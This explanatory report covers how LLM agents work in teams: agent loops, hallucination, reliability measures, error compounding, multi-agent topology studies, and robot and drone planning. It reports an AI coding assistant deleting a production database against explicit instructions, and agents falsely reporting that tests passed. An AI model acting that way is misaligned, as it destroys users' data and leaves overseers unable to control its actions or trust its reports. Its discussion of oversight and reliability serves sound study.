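# Large Language Models in Autonomous Teams: Capabilities, Reliability and Oversight

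## What language models do in autonomous teams

A large language model is a neural network that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what text should come next. On its own, it takes in text and produces text. In recent years, engineers have connected these models to software tools, machines and one another so that they can carry out long tasks with little human direction. An autonomous team is a group of these systems working on a common task, sometimes with robots or people as members. The team can split up work that is too large for one model, and its members can check one another's work. But every member makes mistakes and passes them on with its work, so whether a team is more reliable than a single model depends on how it is put together.

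### The agent loop

Autonomous teams are built from language-model agents, which are large language models that run in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides the loop into three steps: the agent plans how to make progress, acts through the tools available to it and observes the outcome. An agent that gets an error can therefore try something else, whereas a model that answers one prompt gets only one attempt.

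The model only produces text, and ordinary software around it carries out the actions. When an agent is asked to repair a program that crashes, for example, the software sends the model the instruction and plain-language descriptions of the available tools, such as opening a file or running a test. The model responds with a short structured text that names one tool and its inputs. If it requests a test, the software runs the test, adds the resulting error message to the text so far and sends everything back to the model, which may then ask to open the faulty file. The cycle ends when the model produces a final answer instead of a tool request, or when the software reaches a limit on time or cost. The full log of these messages and actions is called the trace, and it is usually the only evidence of what went wrong.

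Reid and colleagues use "harness" for the software that runs the cycle and "scaffold" for the additional software that supplies tools, memory and services. Usage varies, however. Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, includes memory, tool use and control flow in the harness, while OpenAI's *unrolling the codex agent loop* uses the word only for the core loop and execution logic. Whichever name is used, this software determines which actions are possible and can hold an action until a person approves it.

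The software also selects what the model sees, which matters because a language model does not retain new facts from a prompt. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, give the example of a new chief executive at Google. If a user puts the name in the prompt, the model uses it in its answers, but the network does not change, and the next user gets the old name. An agent's memory is thus mostly a set of files that the software stores and feeds back to the model. In a team, several agents may read and write the same files as a shared record.

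Agents do best where the observing step yields a clear signal. Anthropic's *how claude code works* lists verification as a separate phase in its coding agent's loop. Verification is easy to arrange in programming because a test passes or fails within seconds. Reid and colleagues contrast programming with law, where only a qualified practitioner can tell whether the output is good.

### From fixed messages to ordinary language

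Teams of software agents are decades older than language models. In earlier multi-agent systems, programmers wrote down each agent's beliefs, goals and plans, and the agents exchanged messages from a short list of types. *Beyond Self-Talk* (2025), a survey of communication between agents, lists "inform", "request" and "propose" among these types. The agents divided work using standard protocols. In a contract net, for instance, one agent announces a job, others bid for it, and the first awards the contract.

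Bădică and colleagues compare older agent systems with language-model teams, using the example of a buyer's agent that wants a price from a shop's agent. In the older system, the buyer's agent sends a structured message labelled "request", in a vocabulary that both programs share. In a language-model team, it sends the sentence "Find out how much item 66A costs!", and the receiving model has to infer that this is a request. The structured message is short, takes little computation to process and is hard to misread, and designers of such systems could sometimes prove in advance that a bad state such as gridlock would never occur. But it fails when a situation falls outside the shared vocabulary. The plain sentence can handle such situations, but it takes more computation to process, leaves room for misunderstanding and hidden malicious instructions, and may get a different response each time.

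File locks, an older coordination method, make it impossible for two programs to edit a shared file at once. Agents in a language-model team can instead coordinate by announcing what they will do. If one agent announces that it will summarise the meeting notes, the others should leave that job alone. They usually will, but nothing enforces this.

Ordinary language became the default for messages between agents partly so that people could read them, find faults and step in. *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (2025) acknowledges these advantages but finds significant limitations as systems grow. Some companies already combine ordinary language with structured data. In the deployments that Reid and colleagues describe, an agent that routes customer queries passes the whole original request to a specialist agent, sometimes with a structured form attached, which leaves little room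 for miscommunication.

Some researchers from the older tradition object that many multi-agent language-model systems hardly deserve the name, because their agents lack real autonomy and social interaction. This objection is often fair, since only one agent may be active at a time in the routing systems just mentioned. The label matters less for reliability, because a hand-off can lose information whether or not the system counts as multi-agent.

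### Kinds of team and the roles within them

Teams of software agents are most common in programming. Commercial coding agents already start worker agents. An orchestrator agent splits a task, assigns the parts to workers that run in parallel, and combines their results. The team's topology, meaning which agents may send messages to which, is a design choice with its own consequences. Outside programming, such teams were still rare when Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026. Many organisations ran several agents, but few had connected them on purpose. The agents interacted by accident, through shared documents, calendars and code.

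In a team of robots or vehicles, the language model normally handles high-level planning and leaves direct control of the machines to conventional software. Suppose a rescue leader tells a group of drones to search a collapsed building, starting with the stairwells. The model can turn that instruction into a list of search areas, one per drone, while flight software keeps the drones in the air. A mistake has physical consequences, and the team cannot simply run the task again.

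A mixed team is one in which people and language-model agents share the work or the decision. In a common example, a coding assistant writes a change, and a programmer reads it and accepts or rejects it. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter on military teams by a committee of American scientists, predates today's language models but covers a continuing dispute over whether to call a machine a teammate. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued against the word because it misleads users about what they are getting, and he considered "supertool" more honest. The committee kept the metaphor because it directs designers' attention to coordination and mutual back-up, and denied that it implies equal authority. Shneiderman's concern, if anything, applies more strongly to systems that write like a colleague.

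A model can hold several roles in any of these teams. A planner breaks a goal into parts, and a worker carries out one of them. A reviewer checks another member's output for faults before the team accepts it. An interpreter translates between people and machines, as in the drone example. An adviser recommends an action and leaves the choice to a person, whereas a decision-maker's output takes effect without a person intervening. The same model can fill all six roles because the role depends mostly on the instructions and tools that the harness supplies. The consequences of an error vary by role. A worker's mistake may spoil one part of the job, while a planner's mistake can waste the effort of every worker below it, even if they do their parts well. When a reviewer misses a fault, the work doesn't improve, but people trust it more.

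### Hallucination

The best-known failure of language models is hallucination, which is fluent output that either contradicts the material given to the model (intrinsic hallucination) or has no support in fact (extrinsic hallucination). *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the intrinsic form with an invented news item in which a company reports revenue of $2.1 billion and misses analysts' expectations of $2.3 billion. A summary that says the company exceeded expectations contradicts the article, and anyone who has the article can catch the error. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the extrinsic form with a question about a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, to which a model responds by describing the shop's unique collections. A checker cannot detect the invention from the question alone and has to consult other sources.

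Researchers define hallucination by different standards. Bang and colleagues define it as output that is inconsistent with the input or the training data, and treat truth about the world as a separate matter. By their standard, a model whose training data end in September 2023 does not hallucinate when it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, even if the Paris games have since taken place. It does hallucinate if it answers Paris when asked where the 2024 games were held according to a document that places them on Mars. Liu and colleagues want evaluators to state each time which source counts as true and which prevails in a conflict. Separating outdated answers from invented ones helps in choosing a remedy, since newer information can fix the former but the latter call for a model that declines to answer when it lacks the information.

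In agents, the problem affects actions as well as statements. An agent may report that a test passed when the test never ran, or try to press a button that is not on the page. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey, finds that such errors can arise at any stage of an agent's work and often span several steps. In a team, one agent's output is also the next one's input. If an agent accurately summarises another agent's false report, checking the summary against the report will not reveal the error.

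### Reliability, capability and oversight

Capability is what a system can do, and reliability is how dependably it does it across repeated runs and changed conditions. Two agents can have the same average score but differ in reliability. An agent that always solves the same six of ten tasks and never solves the other four scores 60%, as does one that solves each of the ten in 60% of its runs. A manager can soon learn which tasks to give the first agent, but every task is equally uncertain with the second. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference with a consistency score, the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the success rate on a task over repeated runs. The first agent gets 1 and the second 0.04.

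Consistency is one of four dimensions of reliability that the researchers borrow from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people. The others are robustness (whether the agent copes with reworded instructions and faulty tools), predictability (whether its stated confidence matches its results) and safety, here meaning only how much damage its failures do. The researchers ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times per task on two benchmarks. Over that period, accuracy rose far more than reliability, which improved moderately on simulated customer service and barely at all on open-ended assistant tasks. Stated confidence became more accurate and rule violations rarer, but consistency hardly changed. Two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, are limited evidence for a general law, but they are enough to show that consistency does not automatically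 improve with average scores.

An agent's unreliability matters less when a person approves its output before it takes effect, because that person can catch many of the failures. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

Oversight is people's ability to understand, correct and stop a system, and to answer for what it does. The National Academies committee cites a NATO working group's five conditions for meaningful human control. The person must be free to choose, be able to affect the system's behaviour, have time to do so, understand the situation well enough, and be able to predict what the system will do. A stop button meets at most the second condition. Rabanser and colleagues cite an incident in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit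 deleted a production database against explicit instructions. A stop button would have helped only if someone had been watching at that moment. Answerability is a separate requirement, and Reid and colleagues want an identifiable person or body to answer for each agent's actions and for the limits on them. This becomes harder to arrange once agents from different organisations interact.

### The arithmetic of a chain

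Small error rates compound over a long task. If each of a task's n steps succeeds independently with probability p, and nobody repairs failed steps, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the formula for the number of steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, the chance of completing the whole task falls to s after ln s / ln p steps. For an even chance, that is about 69 steps at 99% per step and about 693 at 99.9%, so an improvement that looks negligible on a short test makes tasks ten times as long feasible.

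The formula gives the same success rate whether one agent takes all hundred steps or ten agents take ten each, but every hand-off adds a step that can fail. A team does better only if its members have a higher p on their own parts than a single agent would, or if they fix one another's errors. At 99% per step, a reviewer that catches and fixes half of all errors raises the success rate over 100 steps from 37% to 61%, and one that fixes nine in ten raises it to 90%, provided it introduces no errors of its own.

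Agents repair some of their own errors. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) compared failed runs of an early GPT-4 agent with those of a later model. It found that the later model was markedly better at adapting to mistakes, while the older one tended to repeat the action that had failed. To that extent, pⁿ underestimates an agent's chance of success.

Errors are not independent either, and earlier errors can make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up one at a time. Most models were almost perfect on the first word. Yet even for the best model in that trial, Qwen3 32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. The researchers then inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record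 contained, the worse the models did on later turns. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect, and one of them, GPT-5, completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

Reasoning models also show some dependence of this kind. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) ran four experiments on two of these models, asking for either a given number of steps or twice as many. In every experiment, accuracy on the steps common to both versions was lower in the longer version, and the largest single cause was the longer lists in the prompt. So p can depend on n, and a success rate measured on short tasks may overstate how well an agent will do on long ones.

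Researchers have not settled whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a real task. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's data fitted a constant risk per minute of human working time, which means that doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord abandoned the constant-risk model after an analysis by Gus Hamilton suggested that the risk falls as agents proceed. Zhao objects that curves of success rate against task length cannot show that the risk falls within a task, because they mix easy tasks with hard ones. Suppose half of all tasks have a success rate of 99.9% per step and half have 95%. The average success rate is then 51% at 50 steps and 46% at 100. Squaring 51% would give only 26%, yet the risk per step within each task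 is constant.

In teams, errors can also be correlated across agents. A company can start many agents from a single specification, and Reid and colleagues warn that a flaw in it then appears in all of them at once. A reviewer that runs on the same model as the worker may therefore miss the errors the worker is most likely to make. In that case, the gains from repair are smaller than those calculated by assuming independent errors.

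## Dividing a task among several agents

Hand-offs between agents add errors, and whether a team makes up for them depends largely on whether the task can be split into parts that several agents can work on at once. Experiments have found a large difference between tasks that can be split this way and tasks that can't.

### From the split to the combined answer

Suppose an investor asks whether a planned merger makes sense. An orchestrator splits the question into parts, such as the news coverage, the company's official filings and the effect on its operations. It assigns each part to a worker agent by writing a prompt. The workers search in parallel, and the orchestrator combines their reports into one answer.

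Dividing a task among several agents works well when its parts are independent. When one worker needs another's result, it has to wait or guess. Assigning work also loses information, because each worker has only the information in its prompt. A single agent has access to its whole history at every step, whereas a team has to compress that history into messages. In a team of robots, the assignment also has to suit each machine's position and abilities.

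The orchestrator must also decide how many agents to use for a job. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) mentions that models tend to start 50 agents for a simple task. Anthropic therefore wrote the number of agents into the instructions of Claude Research, in which a lead agent sends others to search the web.

Working in parallel saves time only on the part of a task that can be divided. If a fifth of the work has to happen in order and the rest is split evenly among four agents, the task takes 0.2 + 0.8/4 = 0.4 of the original time. Adding more agents can never bring it below 0.2. Agents can also interfere with one another. This is unlikely when they only read web pages, but coding agents that edit the same files can undo one another's changes.

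If the orchestrator combines the workers' reports by pasting them together, any error in a report ends up in the answer. An orchestrator that compares the reports and sends a worker back to check contradictions can remove some errors, but this takes more time and more tokens, the units of text by which providers charge.

### Four topologies and what they cost

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four team topologies. In an independent team, the agents work without contact and an aggregator collects their results. In a decentralised team, every agent exchanges messages with every other in rounds of debate. In a centralised team, an orchestrator exchanges messages with each worker, but the workers do not contact each other. A hybrid team adds some direct messages between workers to the centralised design.

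| Topology | Approximate number of model calls | Average turns per task | Extra turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | k | 7.2 | none |
| Independent | nk + 1 | 11.4 | 58% |
| Decentralised | dnk + 1 | 26.1 | 263% |
| Centralised | rnk + r | 27.7 | 285% |
| Hybrid | rnk + r + p | 44.3 | 515% |

Here n is the number of agents, k the number of steps each takes per round, d the number of debate rounds, r the number of rounds the orchestrator directs, and p the number of rounds in which workers message one another. With three agents that take three steps per round, three debate rounds need up to 27 calls, plus one to combine the results. Five rounds under an orchestrator need up to 45 calls, plus five for the orchestrator.

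The percentages in the last column measure how many extra turns a team needs for the same task, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response. Kim and colleagues describe them as message overhead, but they match the extra turns exactly, and the independent team has an overhead of 58% even though its members exchange no messages.

The number of communication lines also grows faster in decentralised teams than in centralised ones. A centralised team of ten workers has ten lines, one between each worker and the orchestrator. A decentralised team of ten has 45, one for each pair of agents. Kim and colleagues fitted the curve 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724 to the average number of turns, where n is the number of agents. On this curve, doubling the size of a team roughly triples the turns. They fitted it to teams of at most four agents, so its forecast of about 157 turns for ten agents is an extrapolation.

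### Financial analysis and Minecraft

To find out when the extra turns improve results, Kim and colleagues ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, as single agents and in all four topologies. This came to 260 configurations instead of 270, because one model was no longer available for the last two benchmarks. Every configuration had the same prompts, tools and average budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens per task. In many earlier comparisons, the team had different prompts or more computation than the single agent, so nobody could tell whether teamwork caused the better result.

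The table gives the single agent's success rate and the change relative to it for the best and worst topologies that the researchers report.

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | centralised, +80.8% | independent, +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | decentralised, +9.2% | independent, −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | decentralised, +5.6% | independent, −11% |
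| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | independent, +1.7% | centralised, −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | hybrid, −2.1% | independent, −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | hybrid, −39.1% | independent, −70.0% |

The centralised team raised success on financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, and the independent team lowered it on Minecraft planning from 56.8% to 17.0%. The average change across all tasks and topologies was −0.3%. Someone who added agents regardless of the task would therefore have paid for the extra turns and gained nothing on average.

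One of the Minecraft tasks, crafting a wall out of diorite (a kind of stone), shows how a team can make an easy job harder. A single agent did it in three turns: it looked up the recipe, which calls for six blocks in a two-by-three pattern, moved the blocks onto the crafting grid and crafted the wall. Each turn depended on the one before, so none of the work could be done in parallel.

The centralised team split the same task among three agents, with one researching the recipe, another checking the inventory and a third doing the crafting. But looking up the recipe takes only a moment, and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the crafting needed its own agent. The orchestrator still had to write assignments and read reports. With a fixed token budget, those messages used up tokens that the single agent could spend on planning.

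Financial analysis has the opposite structure. The single agent made one news search and one shallow search of company filings, then spent its next five turns following up leads one at a time and still covered too little. In the centralised team, one agent researched news and regulation, another the filings, and a third the effect on operations. None of them had to wait for the others, and the orchestrator received three fuller reports.

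The budgets were probably less equal than the design intended. Kim and colleagues report that hybrid teams had nearly the same success rate as single agents but only a fifth as many successes per thousand tokens, so the teams must have used about five times as many tokens. Part of the gain on financial analysis may therefore come from extra computation, and the losses on Minecraft planning look worse because they occurred despite it.

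### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also found that teams help less when the single agent is already good. In their statistical model, ignoring smaller terms, the benefit of adding agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236z, where z is the single agent's success rate in standard deviations above the average. The benefit reaches zero at z = 0.17, a success rate of about 45%. Above that, extra agents tend to reduce performance, because there are fewer failures to fix but coordination takes as much effort as before.

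The threshold is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which moves the crossing point a long way in either direction. The 0.236 initially appears statistically significant (p = 0.004), but configurations on the same benchmark resemble one another, and p rises to 0.105 once the researchers allow for this. They call saturation their most robust finding, but after that correction it is mainly the single agent's success rate that remains significant as a predictor of overall success, and this is little help in deciding whether to add agents.

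The benchmarks also make it hard to separate the effect of the 45% threshold from that of task structure. Financial analysis divides well and has a low single-agent score, while Minecraft planning divides badly and has a high one. On office tasks, a decentralised team beat a single agent that succeeded 62.9% of the time, which is above the threshold. The command-line tasks fell below it, yet a centralised team did much worse on them than one agent. The 45% figure is best treated as a reason to measure a single agent's performance before building a team.

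### Two measures of error

In the study's best-known figures, Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, decentralised teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. They estimated these trace-level figures from the tokens in the logs to measure how much extra work coordination failures cause.

Kim and colleagues put a team's failure rate at about 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's. The average success rates in the study give a ratio of 1.18 for independent teams and between 0.98 and 1.03 for the other three topologies. The 17-fold figure therefore does not mean that an independent team gives 17 times as many wrong answers. The single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks on average, so even a team that failed every time would have less than twice as many failures.

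The order of the trace-level figures still makes sense. The independent teams in this experiment could not correct errors because their aggregator pasted results together without comparing them or taking a vote. A better aggregator might have done much better. In centralised teams, the orchestrator could notice when a worker had lost track of something. The share of such omissions was 8.3%, against 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. Coordination errors, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, occurred in 1.8% of cases in centralised teams but 12.4% in hybrid ones, where more channels gave the agents more ways to misunderstand one another.

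### How far the results carry over

The full statistical model explains only a modest part of the variation in success, with an R² of 0.373 on configurations held back from the fitting. A simpler model that uses only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the detailed measurements of messages, overhead and errors add very little when predicting success rates. The full model is better at ranking topologies, and picked the best one for 87% of the held-back configurations.

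The statistical model's predictions were less accurate for newer language models. Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash on the web research benchmark. The statistical model predicted that a hybrid team would be best for all three, but a centralised or decentralised team came first each time. The gains from using a team also varied widely. With GPT-5.2, the best team scored 48%, compared with 45% for a single agent. With Gemini 3.0 Pro, the best team scored 50%, compared with 36%.

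All of these models date from 2025. Single agents have improved greatly since then, so the threshold implies that teams should now help on fewer tasks. But people also give agents harder tasks as the models improve, and a single agent's success rate on those may again be low. The study's exact percentages will become outdated sooner than its contrast between work that can be divided and work that must be done in order.

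The best team size also depends on the model. When Kim and colleagues varied the number of agents from one to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), one to eight copies of a model spoke in turn for three rounds, and then the first copy gave the final answer. With sufficiently capable models, accuracy tended to rise and then fall as the team grew.

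A longer conversation might confuse a model regardless of how many agents take part, so Li and colleagues padded the conversations with neutral filler to a fixed length. Accuracy still rose and then fell as agents were added. In this test, Qwen2.5-72B, a large open model, scored 61% on abstract algebra with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. Each percentage is based on only 51 answers, so the drop from four agents to eight is a difference of four answers. The pattern across several subjects and models is better evidence than any one peak.

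### Searching in parallel

Searches are among the easiest tasks to divide, because one agent's failure to find something does not spoil another's work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compares two ways of searching software for security flaws. In one, the agents worked separately, each on a part of the code assigned by the researchers. In the other, 45 agents with identical prompts shared a forum, chose where to look in 15 open-source projects and reviewed one another's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were valid and new.

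With Claude Mythos Preview, the separate agents found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, or about three per million, and the team of 45 found 266 using 27 million, or about ten per million. But the researchers had confined the separate agents to the core code, and roughly half of the flaws the team found were outside it. Within the core code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

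The team's main advantage was its freedom to search where flaws were easiest to find. Its agents also built tools and specialised, and Anthropic expects such cooperation to work better than separate agents in future, but the experiment does not separate these benefits from the effect of the wider search area. The team found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found, despite using four times as many tokens. This is a reason to use both methods when the aim is to find as many flaws as possible. The choice of model also made a large difference, since a team running on Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

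In September 2026, Anthropic announced a much larger search, in which about 950 Claude agents went through DNA databases for 21 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, that would equal more than two years of work by one agent. Anthropic said the agents had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. The new system's function was still unknown in early October.

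It is disputed whether the find was new. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, CNN reported in October 2026 (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not access them, according to a September 2026 New York Times article (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*). If people narrowed the search beforehand, they did the part of an orchestrator's job that is hardest to automate, and the agents mostly made the work faster.

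### A panel of doctors

Microsoft built its diagnostic system MAI-DxO around a team, although medical diagnosis looks less suitable for one because each test result affects which test to order next. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an early account of the system, describes a simulated panel of physicians with distinct roles that questions the patient, orders tests and weighs the cost of each further test. The roles provide different points of view on one case, which the system works through step by step.

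Microsoft published new results in October 2026. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives the figures with and without the panel. On hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, against 36% for general physicians who worked alone with reference materials. In practice, specialists or teams of doctors would handle such cases. The comparison also doesn't separate the panel's contribution from what the underlying model can do by itself.

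With a short prompt and no panel, GPT-5 solved 78.9% of the hard cases. The panel added only about four percentage points, but it also cut the estimated cost per case by about $3,000, from about $8,400. The gains in accuracy were larger for the newer GPT-5.5, which rose from 72% to almost 87%, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash, which rose from 46.4% to almost 69%. On more ordinary emergency cases, the panel made little or no difference to the accuracy of either GPT model.

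The panel added more to models that scored lower without it, which fits the diminishing returns that Kim and colleagues found. But GPT-5.5 also gained from the panel, even though it scored well above 45% alone. The single agent's short prompt may explain some of that gain, since GPT-5.5 scored lower than its predecessor when each worked alone. A single agent with instructions as careful as the panel's might have closed part of the gap. Choosing a stronger model also helped more than adding the panel, as GPT-5 alone beat Gemini 2.5 Flash with the panel by about ten points.

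### Can one agent with good tools match a team?

A model that can simulate a panel may not need a team. Xiaoxiao Li (2026) tested this in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* by turning the members of a team into skills, which are written instructions that a single agent can call on. One team for school mathematics had an agent that broke the problem into steps, one that calculated and one that checked the result. The single agent did all three tasks in one response, under separate headings.

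Across three such teams, the single agent used 54% fewer tokens and took half the time. It scored 92% in mathematics, compared with the team's 94%, and 88% on questions that require several facts, compared with the team's 84%. Both scored 100% in programming, but that test checked only whether the code was syntactically valid. All agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and none of the tasks required long work with outside tools. The savings are still plausible, because the team had to resend the problem and the earlier answers at every hand-off.

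Li also expects the conversion to work only if the agents' contributions fit into a sequence, all agents see the same history, and all run on the same model. A writer and a critic who take turns meet these conditions, but agents that search independently or hold private information do not. When Li increased the number of skills from 5 to 200, the agent chose the right one reliably up to a certain point and then much less often, especially if several had similar descriptions. It helped to sort the skills into groups and have the agent choose a group first, which restores some of the structure that an orchestrator provides.

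A single agent also struggles when a task involves more material than it can handle in one context. Epoch AI cites an internal test at Anthropic in which Claude Research, which uses several agents, outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2%, but the group used 3.75 times as many tokens. Epoch AI argues that a single agent could not have made good use of that many tokens, because models get confused over long contexts. That argument was reasonable in 2025, but it weakens as models get better at handling long contexts.

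The claim that one agent with good tools matches a team is therefore right for much sequential work, where the single agent is also cheaper. The claim is weakest for broad research, where the financial benchmark shows a large gain for teams even with budgets that were meant to be equal. A team that is no more accurate can also be worth using if it is faster. Anthropic reported that parallel work cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries, and some users will pay several times as much to get an answer within minutes.

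### Models that learn to work together

In most of these teams, the models had to follow a hand-written plan for cooperation. In August 2025, Epoch AI predicted that developers would instead train models to start other agents, divide work and settle conflicts themselves. It expected major announcements within a year or two. If developers do this, results from teams with fixed roles could underestimate what later teams can do.

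An experiment that Anthropic published a year later offers some support. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Here the parts did depend on one another, since a change to the combat rules, for example, can break the code for weapons. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all shared a forum and a code repository. Some swarms were told only to form teams, others had fixed types of team, and in a third version one agent acted as chief executive and assigned the work. Which arrangement a swarm used made little difference.

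The choice of model made a large difference. Anthropic tracked how many proposed changes the agents merged into the common code, and how much of the code in an agent's files came from other agents. In swarms of 80, agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes but merged few. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model tested, combined a high rate of merging with a fair amount of shared code.

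All the games were bad. They ran at speeds unsuited to people, had baffling interfaces, and were very hard to learn. Merged code measures how smoothly agents work side by side, and a swarm can do well on it while producing a game nobody wants to play. Anthropic attributes the poor quality to the models' taste and says the models still need a lot of human direction in this area.

The results do not show whether Sonnet 5 cooperated better because of training aimed at teamwork or some other improvement. General ability alone seems unlikely to explain the difference, because Mythos Preview found more than six times as many security flaws as Opus 4.8, yet its agents avoided shared files in the game experiment just as much as Opus 4.8's did.

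## Language models in teams of robots and vehicles

In a robot team, the language model plans the work and conventional software moves the machines. In tests on real hardware, many failures come from that software or the sensors it depends on.

### From an order to a movement

*LLM-Based Generalizable Hierarchical Task Planning and Execution for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (Borate, Rai B and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot team that received the order "Deliver the blue ball to (4,0)", a position on the floor. The ball lay on a table next to a robot arm, and three wheeled robots could carry a box in formation.

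A central language model, the Task Manager, interpreted the order. Its prompt contained planning rules, a description of the scene and of each robot's abilities, and the conversation so far. The model first sorted the task into one or more of four classes: independent (robots work in parallel), sequential (one waits for another), coordinated (robots move together) and infeasible. This task was sequential and coordinated. The Task Manager then divided the task among the robots by ability. The wheeled robots would carry the box to a catch point, the arm would push the ball off the table into the box, and the wheeled robots would then take the box to (4,0).

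Each robot's own language model also translated the robot's part into a short Python program. The program combined functions that the robot already had, such as finding or reaching an object, and conventional robot software carried them out. After pushing the ball, the arm used its camera to check where the ball had landed. The delivery went ahead if the ball was in the box, but if it was on the floor, the Task Manager made a new plan. No robot could lift the ball back into the box, so the Task Manager sent the user a request to do it.

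Some systems restrict the model to a fixed set of actions instead of letting it write code. Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control*, describe software for twenty simulated robots that accepts only four actions: send robots to a set of places, assemble a formation, disband it, or do nothing. The model can arrange these in sequence or in parallel. Plans built from a fixed set of actions can express less than code, but they are easier to check before the robots move.

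This division of labour goes back to early language-model planners. SayCan combined a model's estimate of how useful a skill would be with a separate estimate of whether the robot could carry it out at that moment. SMART-LLM used a model to split a task into parts and assign them to a team. In RoCo, each robot had its own language agent. The agents talked to each other to agree on a joint plan, and a conventional planner generated the motion.

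Language models are too slow to steer a machine directly. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DynaHMRC*, timed a small model that chose actions for real robots. It took 4.2 seconds on average on a desktop graphics card and 12.4 seconds on a compact computer of the kind robots carry. In those times, a drone flying at 10 metres per second would cover 42 metres and 124 metres. Keeping a drone level takes many corrections per second, so an autopilot has to do it. Dedicated planners usually work out collision-free routes. Tuzov and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which language models failed to plan such routes on maps of rooms and mazes.

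*Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (2025) sets out five levels of automation for drones, from a model that only interprets instructions to one that acts as the autopilot. None of the systems in this section reaches the top level.

### Four flights with three aircraft

In *Collaborative LLM-Based Agents for Autonomous Multi-UAV Mission Execution* (IEEE Aerospace, 2026), Ludwig, Tuohy and Finnigan tested a system in which one operator supervises three uncrewed aircraft that search an area together. The aircraft were quad-planes, which take off vertically and cruise like an aeroplane.

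All the agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. The Mission Supervisor agent took the operator's orders and divided the route among the aircraft. Each aircraft (Red, Yellow and Blue) had its own agent, which checked whether it could carry out a command and monitored the battery. If the operator typed "yellow come home, reassign 25-28 to blue", the model returned structured text with two function calls. One sent Yellow back to its launch point, and the other reassigned waypoints 25 to 28 (positions along the route) from Yellow to Blue. If an order was unclear, the model could ask for clarification. Conventional software passed the function calls to the autopilot, ArduPilot, which flew the aircraft.

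The researchers first tested the system in simulation, where the Supervisor redistributed waypoints when a battery ran down early. They also replayed recorded prompts without any vehicles and had a second language model judge the answers. In the live tests, human pilots launched the aircraft, handed over control at altitude and stayed ready to intervene, while an outside team observed. A flight counted as a success if the system took control on command, divided the mission correctly, flew each aircraft along its waypoints and brought them all back without a pilot's help.

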